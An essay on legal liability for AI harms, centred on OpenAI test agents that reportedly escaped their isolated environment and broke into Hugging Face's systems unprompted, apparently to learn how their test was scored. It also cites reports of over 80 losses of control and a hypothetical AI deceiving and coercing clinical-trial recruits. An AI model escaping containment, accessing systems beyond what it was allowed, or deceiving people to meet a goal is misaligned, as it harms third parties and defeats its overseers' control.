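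The committee wants an AI Bill that would require everyone in the supply chain to exercise due diligence, with heavier duties for those who play a larger part or create more serious risks. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's report drafts no clauses. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also called for a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Either duty would make it easier to show that a developer was careless, but neither would stop the developer from recovering the damages from its customers unless the bill also restricted the contracts between them.

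### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Some agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, although no one had told them to. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In August the independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored.

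California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls this a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety. The suit also relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.

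Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says that the company overlooked signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and obstructed the investigation. It wants an injunction, restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties for 80 would total $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. They could be far higher if the court counted the number of people misled. Either way, the injunction may matter more because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

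OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies' practices are relevant to whether OpenAI was careless, but they aren't conclusive. In 1932 an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few owners supplied them. The reply also suggests that the danger is now well known, which will make the next such incident harder to excuse.

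Two of California's allegations seem at first to contradict each other. The complaint states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", while Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Both can be true, because one is about particular acts and the other about a kind of act. Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out in any one test, and the company runs 50,000 independent tests (invented figures). The chance of at least one breakout is

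1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

Nobody could predict which test would lead to a breakout or which company it would harm. But an engineer who did this calculation beforehand would expect about five breakouts and would be careless not to plan for them. California will have to prove that OpenAI had enough information to do the calculation.

The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, perhaps starting that month. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

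Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI meant its tests to be isolated, so an agent's break-in at a real company may not count. A company that plans a trial outside the laboratory would then have to follow the rules, while one whose agents escape by accident may be exempt, a result the legislators are unlikely to have intended. The Commission might avoid the problem if the agents ran on models that were already on sale, or if it relied on providers' duties to control serious risks from such models.

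California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Laws that ask what someone knew

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face by hand, the obvious charge would have been computer misuse. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorized. The main American federal offence requires intentional access, and California's statute requires the person to act "knowingly".

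It is hard to find anyone who fits these words. The agents are not legal persons. The engineers who started the tests made computers perform functions, but no one has shown that they intended to enter another company's systems. OpenAI is a legal person, but a company normally has knowledge or intent only through the people who work for it.

The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is trying to overcome this. It sued OpenAI in California on 29 September 2026, alleging that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group also blames OpenAI for disabling safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

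American courts generally find wilful blindness only if someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The engineer with the sum above might have believed some breakout was highly probable, but that still isn't knowledge of this intrusion. Similarly, the manager of a large fleet of vans is nearly certain that one of them will injure somebody this year, but no one would say the manager knowingly injured that person. The group's case would be much stronger if an employee saw signs that agents had escaped but let the tests continue, because the knowledge would then concern a breakout that was already happening.

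AB 316 stops a defendant in California from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it doesn't remove another statute's intent requirement. Negligence doesn't require knowledge or intent, because it compares the company's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done.

Negligence law often doesn't cover this kind of loss. Hugging Face presumably lost staff time and money, and neither English nor Californian law usually lets a stranger recover purely financial loss caused by carelessness. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied a neighbourhood. Hugging Face may therefore have to rely on the law that best fits the damage, which requires intent. If the same agents had shut down a hospital's ventilators, an ordinary negligence claim would have covered the injuries.

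### Judging the agent by an objective standard

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, professors at Yale Law School, proposed applying objective standards to AI programs in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They start from the premise that present programs do not have intentions as people do, so a law that depends on intention could give immunity to whoever uses a program in place of a person. Under their proposal, a court could presume that an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether its conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies behind the program would be responsible for the result.

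Under the first version, a court considering the access to Hugging Face would ask whether a person with the same information as the agent would have known that they had no permission to enter. If so, the court would treat the access as knowing and hold OpenAI responsible. It wouldn't have to decide whether an agent can know anything, or find an employee who knew the access was unauthorized.

The best argument for the proposal is that replacing a person with a machine shouldn't reduce what a business owes to others. Suppose careless pharmacy clerks give a wrong dose once in 5,000 answers, or 400 times a year. Under vicarious liability, the pharmacy pays for the injuries from all 400. If it replaces the clerks with the learned assistant and wrong doses fall to 100 a year, it may pay for none of them, because everyone took reasonable care in choosing and testing the assistant. The pharmacy would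 have a financial reason to switch even if the assistant were no safer than the clerks. If a court judged each answer by the standard of a careful pharmacist, the pharmacy would pay for the injuries from all 100, and would save money only because fewer patients were hurt.

This comes close to vicarious liability for a machine, which the Taskforce says English law doesn't allow. A legislature could allow it without creating electronic persons, by attributing the machine's conduct to the business that uses it.

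The standard of care is difficult to choose. A careful pharmacist would never recommend a tenfold overdose to a baby, so judging each answer against what a careful pharmacist would say makes the pharmacy strictly liable for nearly every such mistake. Ayres and Balkin also describe a duty to reduce risk reasonably. That standard applies to the developer's whole process and would often excuse a rare error, so the two standards give opposite results for a careful developer. Human standards may also be too low in other cases. An agent that can check a prescription against every published drug interaction in a second should perhaps have to catch interactions that a good pharmacist would miss.

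The presumption of intent is harder to defend in criminal law, where a conviction carries blame and can lead to prison. It would be wrong to convict an engineer of deliberate hacking just because a program did something that would have been deliberate in a human. This objection is much weaker against a civil claim by Hugging Face for the cost of repairing its systems, and a legislature could limit the presumption to such claims.

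### Strict liability for dangerous activity

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that courts should go further for the most advanced systems and treat training and deploying them as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. A company that blasts near houses pays for the damage however careful it was. American courts generally apply this rule to activities that aren't in common use and that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

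Strict liability suits this risk because judges know little about how to make advanced AI safe. In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and for some dangers no one has invented one yet. A developer that has to pay for harm regardless of fault has a reason to look for a precaution, or to delay a release if it can't find one.

Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because a company bankrupted by the damages can't pay them in full. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. In one example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and some fall ill. The injuries are limited, but the behaviour suggests that a similar system could do enormous harm.

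Suppose that a developer's agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, and that the company and its insurers could pay at most $50 billion. Suppose also that three near misses a year reach court. Then

expected loss that nobody could pay = ($500 billion − $50 billion) ÷ 10,000 = $45 million a year

punitive damages per near miss = $45 million ÷ 3 = $15 million

The main objection to the method is that all these figures are invented. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten in either direction about the chance of a disaster, which would put the award anywhere from $1.5 million to $150 million. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, though Weil would drop that requirement. The US Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

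The condition about common use is another obstacle. More than a billion people use AI, most of them for low-risk tasks such as writing letters or finding recipes. A court would have to distinguish training the most powerful models from ordinary use, and that distinction would keep changing. The dosage assistant would probably count as ordinary use, since pharmacy is not considered an abnormally dangerous activity even though doctors and pharmacists also make mistakes.

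Strict liability could also deter useful work. Developers would pay for all the harm but could charge for only part of the benefit, because much of the value of a new drug or a safer bridge goes to people who never paid the developer. This is a reasonable objection to a broad rule. It is weaker against a rule limited to systems that could cause a catastrophe, because they could also do far more harm to strangers than the developer could pay for.

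An English court would almost certainly leave the question of strict liability to Parliament. In 1947 the House of Lords refused to create general strict liability for dangerous activities, in a case about an inspector injured by a shell that exploded in a munitions factory. An older English rule imposes strict liability when something dangerous escapes from a person's land, but it protects neighbouring land, not people, and an agent that leaves a test environment doesn't escape in that sense.

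The Future of Life Institute published a model bill in July 2026 that would apply the rule for ultra-hazardous activities to those who "develop and release" the most powerful systems, if those systems cause catastrophic harm. Hugging Face could not use such a rule, because the agents were still in testing and the damage was not catastrophic. Weil's rule would cover testing, but it is mainly about physical harm, so Hugging Face would also have trouble using it to recover a purely financial loss.

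A compensation fund could pay such losses without anyone having to prove intent, carelessness or abnormal danger. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses such funds for harm by AI agents, along with ordinary liability and immunity for developers who accept audits and disclose how they work. If every developer paid the same amount into the fund, a company that ran careless tests would pay no more than its competitors. Contributions would have to rise with each company's record of incidents, which would give companies a reason to hide incidents unless the law required them to report.
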